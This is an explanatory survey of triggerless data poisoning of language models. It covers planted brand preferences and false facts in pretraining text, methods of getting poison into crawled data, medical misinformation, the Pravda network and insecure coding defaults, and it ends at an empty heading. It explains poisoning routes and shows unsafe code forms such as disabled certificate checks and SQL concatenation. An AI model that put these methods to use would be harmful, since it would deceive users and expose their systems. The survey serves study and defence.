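# Data poisoning without a trigger: how training data shifts a language model's defaults

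## What a default is, and how poisoning without a trigger changes it

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a machine-learning system learns from, so that the system does something its developer did not intend. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, those examples are web pages, computer code, sample conversations and people's ratings of answers. Most research on data poisoning concerns backdoors. A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or other feature the attacker chose in advance. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces the output the attacker selected.

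An attacker can also poison training data without a trigger, which changes the model's answers to ordinary requests. The poisoning affects choices that those requests leave open, such as which library a program imports, which brand the model mentions first, or which fact an answer assumes.

### Defaults as rates

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is therefore a product over its tokens:

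p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Someone who asks for a script that downloads a file seldom says which library it should use. A model's default is what it does when a request leaves such a choice open. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same request can produce different choices. Some products always take the most probable token, but the choice still varies with how people word the request. A default is therefore a rate, the share of answers in which the model makes a given choice, and poisoning raises or lowers that rate.

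Measuring a shift means comparing two rates. The success rate is the share of test requests on which the poisoned model shows the poisoned behaviour, and the baseline rate is the share on which a comparable model without the poison does the same. A success rate of 60% indicates a large shift if the baseline is 2%, but little or no shift if the baseline is 58%.

Some studies use a coarser measure. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested planted preferences by comparing the probability of an answer favouring the planted option with that of an answer favouring its rival. They counted a success whenever the planted answer was more probable, and reported how much the success rate rose over unpoisoned models. This score changes when the planted answer's relative probability rises from 49% to 51%, but not when it rises from 5% to 45%, which users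 would notice far more.

### What each training stage takes in

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a web-scale dataset. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. Preference tuning follows, using judgements of which answers are better, including users' ratings. Developers may also use distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A default can pass from teacher to student this way.

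Olmo 3 is an open model family with public training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that its pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens, while all training after the base model was finished used 45 billion, less than a hundredth as many. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" stage between the two, on 100 billion tokens of higher quality. The preference data is smaller still, at about 260,000 pairs of answers. This estimate comes from *GAW-PO* (2026), which used 209,000 pairs, or 80% of the original set.

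The stages also differ in how closely people check the data. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often check their fine-tuning and preference data by hand, whereas nobody can read a pretraining set. Almost anyone can add text to a pretraining set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that attackers can do so through public comments on the web. Pretraining data is therefore easier for an attacker to reach than the data used in later stages, but the poisoned text is diluted far more. Outsiders can sometimes contribute to the later stages too. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, note that developers may collect example answers and feedback from large numbers of people.

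### The parts of an attack

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, went through 65 papers whose terms often clashed, and proposed describing every attack by four parts:

- The poison set is the group of examples the attacker picks out, for instance all requests for a script that contacts a server.
- The trigger function, T, rewrites the input side of those examples. A companion function, L, rewrites the answer, so that a clean example (x, y) becomes (T(x), L(y)).
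- The poison behaviour is the change in output that the attacker wants.
- Deployment covers how the attack reaches its victim. In data poisoning the attacker alters only the data; in model poisoning the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model. Deployment also settles whether inputs must carry a trigger once the model is in use.

For a classic backdoor, T inserts something into the input. In the triggerless case, T leaves the input unchanged (T(x) = x), which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger. The poisoned examples differ from clean data only in their answers. The attacker expects the behaviour on any input of the kind in the poison set, so the choice of poison set alone determines the attack's scope. Fendley and colleagues also allow for a mixed case, in which the training data contains a trigger but inputs to the finished model need none. This still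 counts as triggerless poisoning because the attack needs no trigger when the model is used.

The scheme comes from work on classifiers, where every example has a separate label that an attacker can falsify. Pretraining text has no labels, and attackers on language models often add new documents rather than change existing ones. A poisoned example is therefore any training example that someone inserted or altered so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The poison count is the number of such examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. The rate can differ depending on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1% by examples but 1.8% by tokens, because the poisoned answers were long.

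Training on an example makes its answer somewhat more probable in similar contexts and the alternatives less probable. When an attacker targets a default, the clean data contains many similar contexts with the ordinary answer, and training on these counteracts the poison. This doesn't happen with a secret word, because no clean example contains it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a near-constant number of poisoned samples can install a backdoor. The lack of counteracting clean examples may be part of the reason, which is grounds for not assuming that the result holds for defaults.

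### A worked example

When a program opens an encrypted connection to a server, it normally checks the server's certificate, a digital document that identifies the server. Without this check, an eavesdropper can pose as the server and read everything. Programmers sometimes turn the check off, for example to connect to a test machine, and some of that code ends up on the public web. To use invented figures, a model trained on this code might turn the check off in 3 of every 100 scripts when the prompt doesn't mention certificates. After poisoning without a trigger, it would do so in 30 of 100, whereas a backdoored model would reach that rate only when the prompt contains a secret word.

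| Model | Check off, ordinary request | Check off, request with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Poisoned without a trigger | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Backdoored | 3 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

Triggerless poisoning exposes every programmer who asks for such a script without mentioning certificates. The attacker doesn't need to know who these programmers are, but can't choose among them. The backdoor harms only people whose input contains the secret word, so someone has to insert the word. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, consider this impractical for code completion, where the input is whatever the developer has already written.

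If a tester reads ten scripts written in response to ordinary requests, the chance that at least one has the check turned off is about 26% with the unpoisoned model and about 97% with the triggerless poison. With the backdoor, the chance is also about 26%, and reading ten thousand scripts would not help detect the backdoor unless a request happened to contain the trigger word. Zhang and colleagues found that a model they had backdoored to produce gibberish was indistinguishable from an unpoisoned one as long as the trigger was absent.

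In principle, triggerless poisoning is easier to observe than poisoning with a trigger. But the tester has to think of counting certificate checks, among the thousands of things a script might do, and needs a comparable clean model to learn that the normal figure is 3. No single script reveals the poisoning, because the clean model sometimes writes scripts with the same flaw, and they all run. The poisoned model also does the right thing seven times out of ten. An audit, which is a search of a finished model for behaviour its developer did not intend, therefore has to compare rates to find shifted defaults.

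### From every request to a secret string

Poisoning can change a model's behaviour on every request, only on requests containing one secret string, or under conditions in between, and researchers have built attacks across most of this range. In the broadest attacks, the behaviour appears whatever the user asks, like a verbal tic. Other attacks tie the behaviour to a topic. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour one brand of printer over another, or to get a comparison between two rivers wrong. They describe this as changing the model "globally", though only people who ask about the printers or the rivers will see the change. *PoisonForge* studies task-level poisoning, where the behaviour depends on the type of task. For example, the model works a chosen name or place into its stories, while other tasks look almost unchanged.

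Features that many inputs share are closer to the backdoor end. Tran and colleagues used the formatting style of a developer's existing code as a trigger. Fendley and colleagues discuss backdoors that activate on a certain date. If the surrounding system gives the model today's date, the behaviour begins for everyone at once, and nobody has to plant a trigger in the input. The secret string, which no honest user would type, is at the far end.

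One workable way to tell whether a condition is a trigger is to remove it and see whether the user is still making the same request. If a request for a script contains a secret word, the user still wants the same script without it, so the word is a trigger. A question about printers is no longer a question once the printers are removed, so its topic is not a trigger. From here on, "triggerless" therefore includes behaviour tied to a topic or a task. Code style counts as a trigger, because a formatting tool can change the layout without changing what the developer wants. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *Localize-and-Detect* when they observe that a task is not a stretch of text an auditor can insert or remove.

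The distinction between a trigger and a default is not always clear. Tran and colleagues found that 68 of 100 leading Python projects enforce a code style on contributions. If an attacker uses a code style as the trigger, a developer who always writes in that style gets the unsafe code by default and has no reason to suspect a trigger. Conversely, a topic so obscure that only the attacker raises it works like a secret word. Tran and colleagues also report that a model poisoned with a fixed trigger, such as a set word, becomes more likely to write unsafe code even for prompts without the trigger, so a backdoor can shift the default too.

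Papers differ in what they call a backdoor or a triggerless attack. Tran and colleagues classify an earlier attack as a backdoor, although it has no trigger by the test above: it made models recommend weak encryption whenever the code called an encryption function. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) explains that in older work on image classifiers, "triggerless" meant that the attacker did not change the input at test time, and the goal was usually to get one particular picture misclassified. A shifted default instead affects a whole class of requests.

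### Attack and accident

A model's defaults can shift without anyone intending it. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traced the models' habit of using goblins in metaphors to a reward, a score that steers training, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them, and OpenAI later found many goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples. It suspects a loop in which a model's own rewarded outputs become training data and reinforce the habit. The habit could be detected only from the rising rate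 of mentions, not from any single answer.

Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws of this kind out of their taxonomy, which covers only failures caused by an adversary. That makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, but it helps less when a developer has just found a rate of 30% where 3% was normal, because the model may look the same whether or not an adversary caused the change. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the examples, regardless of why they were written, so identical files from a saboteur and a careless contractor produce the same model if the developer trains on them in the same way.

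Evidence of intent has to come from who published the files, when they did so, and who gains from the shift. Attackers' examples may differ from accidental ones, for instance by being more repetitive, and the resulting models may then differ too, but a change in the model is weak evidence by itself. *Localize-and-Detect* notes that harmless fine-tuning also shifts next-token probabilities, so its method then looks for content that keeps recurring in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appears in the original model's. A frequent enough accidental tic would also meet that criterion.

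### Training-time shifts and run-time instructions

Some influences change a model's answers without changing the model. The company running a chatbot usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Many products also fetch documents while they run and add them to the input. An attacker who tampers with those documents can steer the answers. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an attack at inference time, separate from poisoning. Its effect lasts as long as the altered text is in the input.

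The two kinds of influence can overlap, as they did with the goblins. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex that suppressed mentions of the creatures. The trained model still had the habit, and OpenAI published a way to start Codex without the instruction so that users could bring the creatures back. To find out which kind of influence is at work, a tester can run the model with no system prompt or retrieved documents and count the mentions again. Customers of a hosted product often cannot do this because they do not control what the operator adds before their requests.

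An assistant may read a web page today as a search result, and a crawler may collect the same page for the next model's pretraining. Deleting the page afterwards ends its influence on searches but doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

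## False facts and brand preferences planted in pretraining text

A false claim on a web page becomes a model's default only if a crawler collects the page, the developer's filters keep it, pretraining on it shifts the model's probabilities, and that shift lasts through fine-tuning and preference tuning. Researchers have mostly studied these steps in separate experiments.

### The first demonstration

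Zhang and colleagues were the first to pretrain language models from scratch on poisoned text and then check what remained after later training. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that differ in a factual way, such as two mountains of different heights. For each product pair they picked the favoured product at random, and for each factual pair they planted the wrong answer. They used the language model GPT-4o to write 50 questions about each pair, with an answer for each side. They put 40 of these questions into the training data with the planted answer and kept the other 10 for testing, so that a model could not score well just by reciting memorised dialogues.

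The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. The researchers used a different format for fine-tuning, because a real attacker would not know that format in advance. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, and were scattered at random through the data. The researchers then applied clean fine-tuning and preference tuning.

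After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the planted products and false facts more often than clean models did. One 7-billion-parameter model, asked whether Texas is larger than California, answered that Texas is slightly smaller and made up areas for both states to match. Another model, tested before fine-tuning, recommended the planted printer brand and listed reasons. The sample dialogues in the paper contain only bare claims, so the models seem to have made up the supporting details. Two of the study's three backdoors also persisted, but the one meant to unlock harmful answers did not.

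The paper's best-known finding, that poisoning can persist at 0.001% of the training data, comes from the backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested planted beliefs only at 0.1%, but all 100 pairs appear to have shared that 0.1% in one model, so each pair would have had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the data. Each pair's 40 short dialogues would then have been repeated hundreds of times.

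Every test question named both rival brands. Someone shopping for a printer is more likely to ask which one to buy without naming any, and the study did not measure how often the model mentions the planted brand in response to such questions. The results show that pretraining text can bias a comparison between two named brands, but they are weaker evidence that it changes which brand the model suggests when the user names none.

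### From web page to training set

Poisoning 0.1% of a training set is realistic only if an attacker can get that much text into it. Zhang and colleagues base their case that this is possible on a 2024 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* showed how outsiders could alter data that developers already relied on. Some public datasets list web addresses without storing copies of the pages, so anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later downloads from it contain. Developers also train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it even if an editor soon reverts the article. Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could change 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the predecessor of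 Olmo 3, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of that data.

That calculation looks less favourable to the attacker on newer data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. The same multiplication then gives about 0.004%, although shares of documents and shares of tokens are not strictly comparable. About 97% of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so Graf and colleagues asked how much of that archive an attacker could reach by posting public comments on other people's sites.

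They did not post anything on real sites. They took archived pages that already had comments, replaced the comments in their own copies with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the software that built Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training set is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

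≈ 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first factor comes from a scan of 181,857 pages, 3.4% of which had comments. The second is the share of planted comments, 71.9%, that remained after menus and other clutter were stripped from each page to leave plain text. The third combines three filters. Rule-based checks on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and an automatic quality score kept 47.1% of those that passed both. A check for duplicate documents made no difference.

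Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page.

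Each attempt to poison a page has a 0.13% chance of success. Graf and colleagues observe that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would reach that share only by trying every page in the crawl. A million attempts would yield about 1,300 poisoned documents, however large the crawl is. In earlier work, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place that many. There is no equivalent figure for how many documents it takes to plant a brand preference.

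There are other reasons to think the estimate is high. The 3.4% includes all pages where comments appear, even if a stranger couldn't add one. In a breakdown by platform, at most 23% of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. Counting only those would lower the 0.13% to about 0.03%, which is less than Wikipedia's share. Attackers can register accounts, but site owners also have moderators and spam filters, which the simulation leaves out.

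A planted comment is also only a small part of its page. It is 37.5 words long, or roughly 50 tokens. If each page had 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), comments on 0.13% of all pages would make up about 0.0065% of the training tokens.

Online advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but they proved unworkable as a way to plant text in pretraining data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because ads load only after the archive has saved the page. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in full, they found no advertiser's words in the text a crawler would collect.

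Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages that had passed every filter. The planted claim survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. The strings of random characters used in the gibberish backdoor survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger of another backdoor in 6.7%. Paraphrasing removes odd strings but keeps the meaning, which is enough to plant a preference, so it is a much better defence against backdoors than against triggerless poisoning.

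### What planted comments do to a model

In the training experiment, Graf and colleagues put the poison directly into the data, so the results do not depend on the inclusion estimate. They reused three pairs of rivals from Zhang and colleagues (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one company, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens of Dolma 3 web text per parameter. Poison for one pair made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of each poisoned model's training tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, without preference tuning.

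The score, taken from Zhang and colleagues, is the share of questions on which the planted answer is more probable than its rival. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
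|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% means 520,000 poisoned tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length used in the inclusion test. This moved the model by 11.2 points before fine-tuning. A hundred times as much poison moved it by 19.0 points, so 520,000 tokens were enough for most of that effect. At the lowest rate, larger models shifted more, but they had also seen more poisoned tokens because their training sets grew with their size. It is unclear from the table alone whether model size or the number of poisoned tokens explains the larger shift.

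Fine-tuning removed most of the shift in the larger models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a shift of 2 to 3 points at every poison rate, slightly more at the middle rate than at the highest. With 20 test questions for each of three pairs, differences this small may be mostly noise. Poison written as plain prose, without dialogue markers, worked about as well as the other formats before fine-tuning (+18.2 points at the largest size), but its effect afterwards was −0.3 points.

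The two halves of the study are harder to combine at the scale of a real model. Of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, 0.001% is about 59 million, or 1.2 million comments. If the amount of poison has to grow in proportion to the dataset, an attacker with a 0.13% chance of success per page would have to try about 900 million pages. Most of these would have no comment section, but the attacker would still have to post about 30 million comments. If a fixed number of examples is enough at any scale, the task is far smaller.

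### Why the two studies disagree about persistence

Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived both fine-tuning and preference tuning, whereas Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone removed nearly all of the effect in their larger models. The disagreement may be partly because Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after later training, so even a reliable rise of two or three points would count. They show the size of the belief shift in charts but don't give figures in the text.

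Neither model size nor the amount of poison explains the rest. Zhang and colleagues used larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison. Graf and colleagues' largest model saw up to 52 million tokens of poison per pair, while Zhang and colleagues' models saw only about a million, if all the pairs shared one budget.

The choice of claims may matter. Half of Zhang and colleagues' pairs were factual errors. A clean model that has learned the right answer starts well below 50% on the wrong one, so poisoning has more room to raise the score. Graf and colleagues tested only brands, on which their clean models showed almost no preference. But the clean data also contains plenty of text about facts such as which mountain is taller, and training on it should counteract the planted error.

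The format of the poisoned text is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs in five chatbot formats, which may teach a model that an assistant answers this way in any format. Graf and colleagues used one format per model. Graf and colleagues' comparison suggests that format matters, since plain prose left no trace in the largest model after fine-tuning, while text marked as dialogue left a slight one.

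Graf and colleagues also changed the test, questioning each model in the poison's own format before fine-tuning and in the new chat format afterwards. Some of the fall from 19.0 points to 2.6 may therefore come from the change of format, and the preference may remain for questions that resemble the poison. The smallest model kept 40% of its shift under the same change, so the format is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

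The two teams also fine-tuned on different data, and neither team varied its own. The format of the poison and the fine-tuning data are the most likely explanations, but neither study can separate their effects.

Giving Graf and colleagues' poisoned base models the fine-tuning that Zhang and colleagues used would be a direct test.

### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) measured how much false text it takes to make a language model produce medical errors. They used The Pile, a popular public training set that includes medical literature. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and replaced original text with some of them.

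In one experiment, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. If that is a relative increase, the absolute change is smaller. TechSpot reports that at the same poison rate, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but this figure is hard to interpret without the error rate for clean models, which also make medical errors. The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles did not target.

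Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. They kept the poison rate at 0.001% and scaled up the number of articles. The estimate covers only the cost of writing the articles. The researchers put theirs straight into the dataset, but a real attacker's articles would also have to be collected by a crawler and pass a developer's filters.

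*Don't Trust Doctor LLM* quotes the researchers as saying that the poisoned models matched clean ones on the standard public tests for medical language models. The questions in these tests cover much of medicine, so a model can get worse on vaccines without losing many points. A developer who relied on the overall score would have released the poisoned model.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, though its usefulness also depends on how many correct answers it flags. It needs neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison, and it works on accidental errors as well as planted ones. It suits medicine because experts have compiled such databases. A planted brand preference would need a different check because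 no reference work lists the correct brand.

### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the most discussed case is a group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, describes 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in a report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project counted 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. The German broadcaster DW cites NewsGuard's finding that some of the sites draw only around 1,000 visitors a month, which led analysts to suspect that the articles are meant for crawlers and chatbots.

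The volume is large enough to matter in principle. If each article had 500 tokens (an invented figure), a year's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.03% of a training set the size of Olmo 3's. That rate is within the range Graf and colleagues tested. But the articles cover many claims in dozens of languages, and filters would remove some articles, so the rate for any one claim would be far lower.

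*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports NewsGuard's audit of ten leading chatbots. When asked about 15 false claims that the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez present this as proof that the network has infected Western AI systems.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from each of two countries, collecting 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%)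 supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids, which are subjects on which little reliable text exists. The chatbots never cited a Pravda site when asked about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. All 34 citations came from narrow questions that closely matched stories on those sites, and a chatbot that searches for such a story finds little else. The researchers argue that successful manipulation of the models would have shown up across all kinds of questions.

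The argument is stronger for search than for training, because citations show which pages a chatbot retrieved but not which claims it absorbed in pretraining. In the same data, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Those answers could come from training, other websites or invention, and the study's data are not enough to determine which. Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out invention, or a campaign aimed at particular voids.

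An attack can also succeed in a data void. Whatever the cause of the void, a claim that nobody else writes about should be easier to plant than one that newspapers have debunked, because the training data contains little clean text to counteract it. Few users would ask about such a claim, though, which limits the harm.

Newer measurements vary widely because they use different questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, built an automated audit to replace small sets of hand-picked questions. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers (*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026). Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but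 they cited reliable news sources far more often.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on data voids and found much higher rates. With live web search, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. When the testers asked Mistral the same question eight times, it gave four different kinds of answer, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

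The think tank Demos examined another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the outlet's claims, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos highlighted false material placed on credible-looking sites so that chatbots would find it when searching.

### Training or live search

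These audits describe what users see, which mixes what the model learned in training with what it has just read. Dropping a site from the search results can keep the model from reading it there, but can't remove what the model learned from it in training.

GDI tested Claude with and without a list that excluded 191 sites from its search results. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Ten answers agreed with the claim without the list and 13 did with it, but the sample is too small to show whether the list made a difference. These results don't establish that the claims came from training, because other sites may repeat the same stories, and some of GDI's questions concerned events of summer 2026, which a model trained earlier could know only from search.

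A cleaner test would ask the model, with search turned off, about claims that circulated well before its training data ended. Even then, the model could have learned a false claim from other pro-Kremlin outlets, because the Pravda network's sites largely republish their material. To measure the network's own effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the network's articles and one without, and compare how often each repeats the claims.

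The network's text can also reach a training set without a crawler visiting its sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocks all 150 domains would still collect any claims those contributors copied into the articles.

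## Insecure coding habits

Insecure code usually works, so users have less reason to doubt it than a claim about a vaccine, which they can look up. The program runs, returns the right result and passes its tests, and the flaw matters only when someone exploits it. Programmers can write most operations in several ways that behave alike in normal use, and often at least one of them is unsafe. Requests for code seldom specify which one to use, so the model uses its default.

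### Safe and unsafe forms of the same line

These examples are in Python, a widely used programming language.

| Task | Safer form | Unsafe form | What the unsafe form allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page over an encrypted connection | `requests.get(url)` | `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | An eavesdropper can pose as the server |
| Encrypt data | `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)` | `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)` | Anyone who sees the encrypted data can tell which parts repeat |
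| Find a user in a database | `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))` | `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")` | A visitor can type text that the database treats as a command |

The first row is the certificate check again. The second row uses AES, a standard cipher that encrypts data in small blocks, and the mode determines how it treats successive blocks. ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption. CBC mode mixes each block with the one before it. In the third row, the unsafe form pastes the name into the query, while the safer form sends the two separately so that the database can't run the name as code. Both forms find the same user for most names, but with the unsafe form, a visitor who types a fragment of database code can read other people's records, a flaw known as SQL injection.

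Secure and insecure code can differ by only a few tokens. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which changing two tokens makes a secure connection insecure. The unsafe snippets in its dataset are also shorter, averaging 24 tokens against 31 for the safe ones, because safe code often includes an extra check. Names can be misleading too. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) notes that Python's `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` option looks outdated but selects modern protocols, whereas `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` selects an old protocol with known weaknesses.

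Whether a model writes safe or unsafe code often depends on its probabilities at a single point in the program. Poisoning can change those probabilities without changing the rest of the program.

Users who write shorter requests leave more of these choices to the model's defaults. According to Tran and colleagues, senior engineers prefer assistants that complete code as they type, which keeps them in control. Novices benefit more from coding agents, which build whole features from a short request.

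### What models learn from public code

A model can pick up unsafe habits without an attacker. Schuster and colleagues trained a code completion model on 2,800 of the most popular Python projects on GitHub. Before any poisoning, the model gave ECB an average probability of 7.8% at points where a program selects an encryption mode, and gave SSLv3 21.4% where it selects a protocol version. It almost never ranked either one first, but ECB was among its top five suggestions in every test. Some of Python's own functions used SSLv3 by default until 2016, and it was still common in older code. Two of the three real projects that the researchers used as case studies already misused encryption in other ways.

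*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) is the best-known early test of a commercial assistant, GitHub Copilot. The researchers gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a known type of weakness could arise. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The scenarios were chosen for their relevance to security, so this figure does not apply to Copilot's code in general.

Later figures for Copilot are similar in size. A review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), cites one study that found security problems in 44% of its code and another that found them in 24.5% of its JavaScript snippets. The second study, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), is closer to everyday use because the researchers collected code that developers had kept in real projects. To tell whether Copilot is worse than the programmers it learned from,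 one would also need the rate for human code on the same tasks.

The second study was possible because code written by Copilot is on GitHub, where developers of later models gather training data. A model's unsafe habits can therefore pass to its successors, as the habit of mentioning goblins may have done in OpenAI's models.

Tran and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found that the unmodified models do not reliably write vulnerable code. Reliability is the standard an attacker would use, though. A model that wrote a vulnerable query in one program out of five would not meet it but would still be a hazard.

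All these figures come from models older than the best ones of late 2026, and none comes from testing the same model with and without a request for secure code. Newer models are much better at programming, but their defaults may still be unsafe. Even with no attacker involved, coding agents have produced patches that fixed the reported bug and passed every functional test but still contained a vulnerability.

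Tran and colleagues also tried using vulnerable code from public projects as poison. This worked badly because the code was low quality and did too many different things, so they had to generate a large set of clean, well-organised examples instead. This suggests that a model learns less from a bad example on the web than from one an attacker has prepared, and that accidental habits come from the sheer number of bad examples.

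### Poisoned code completion

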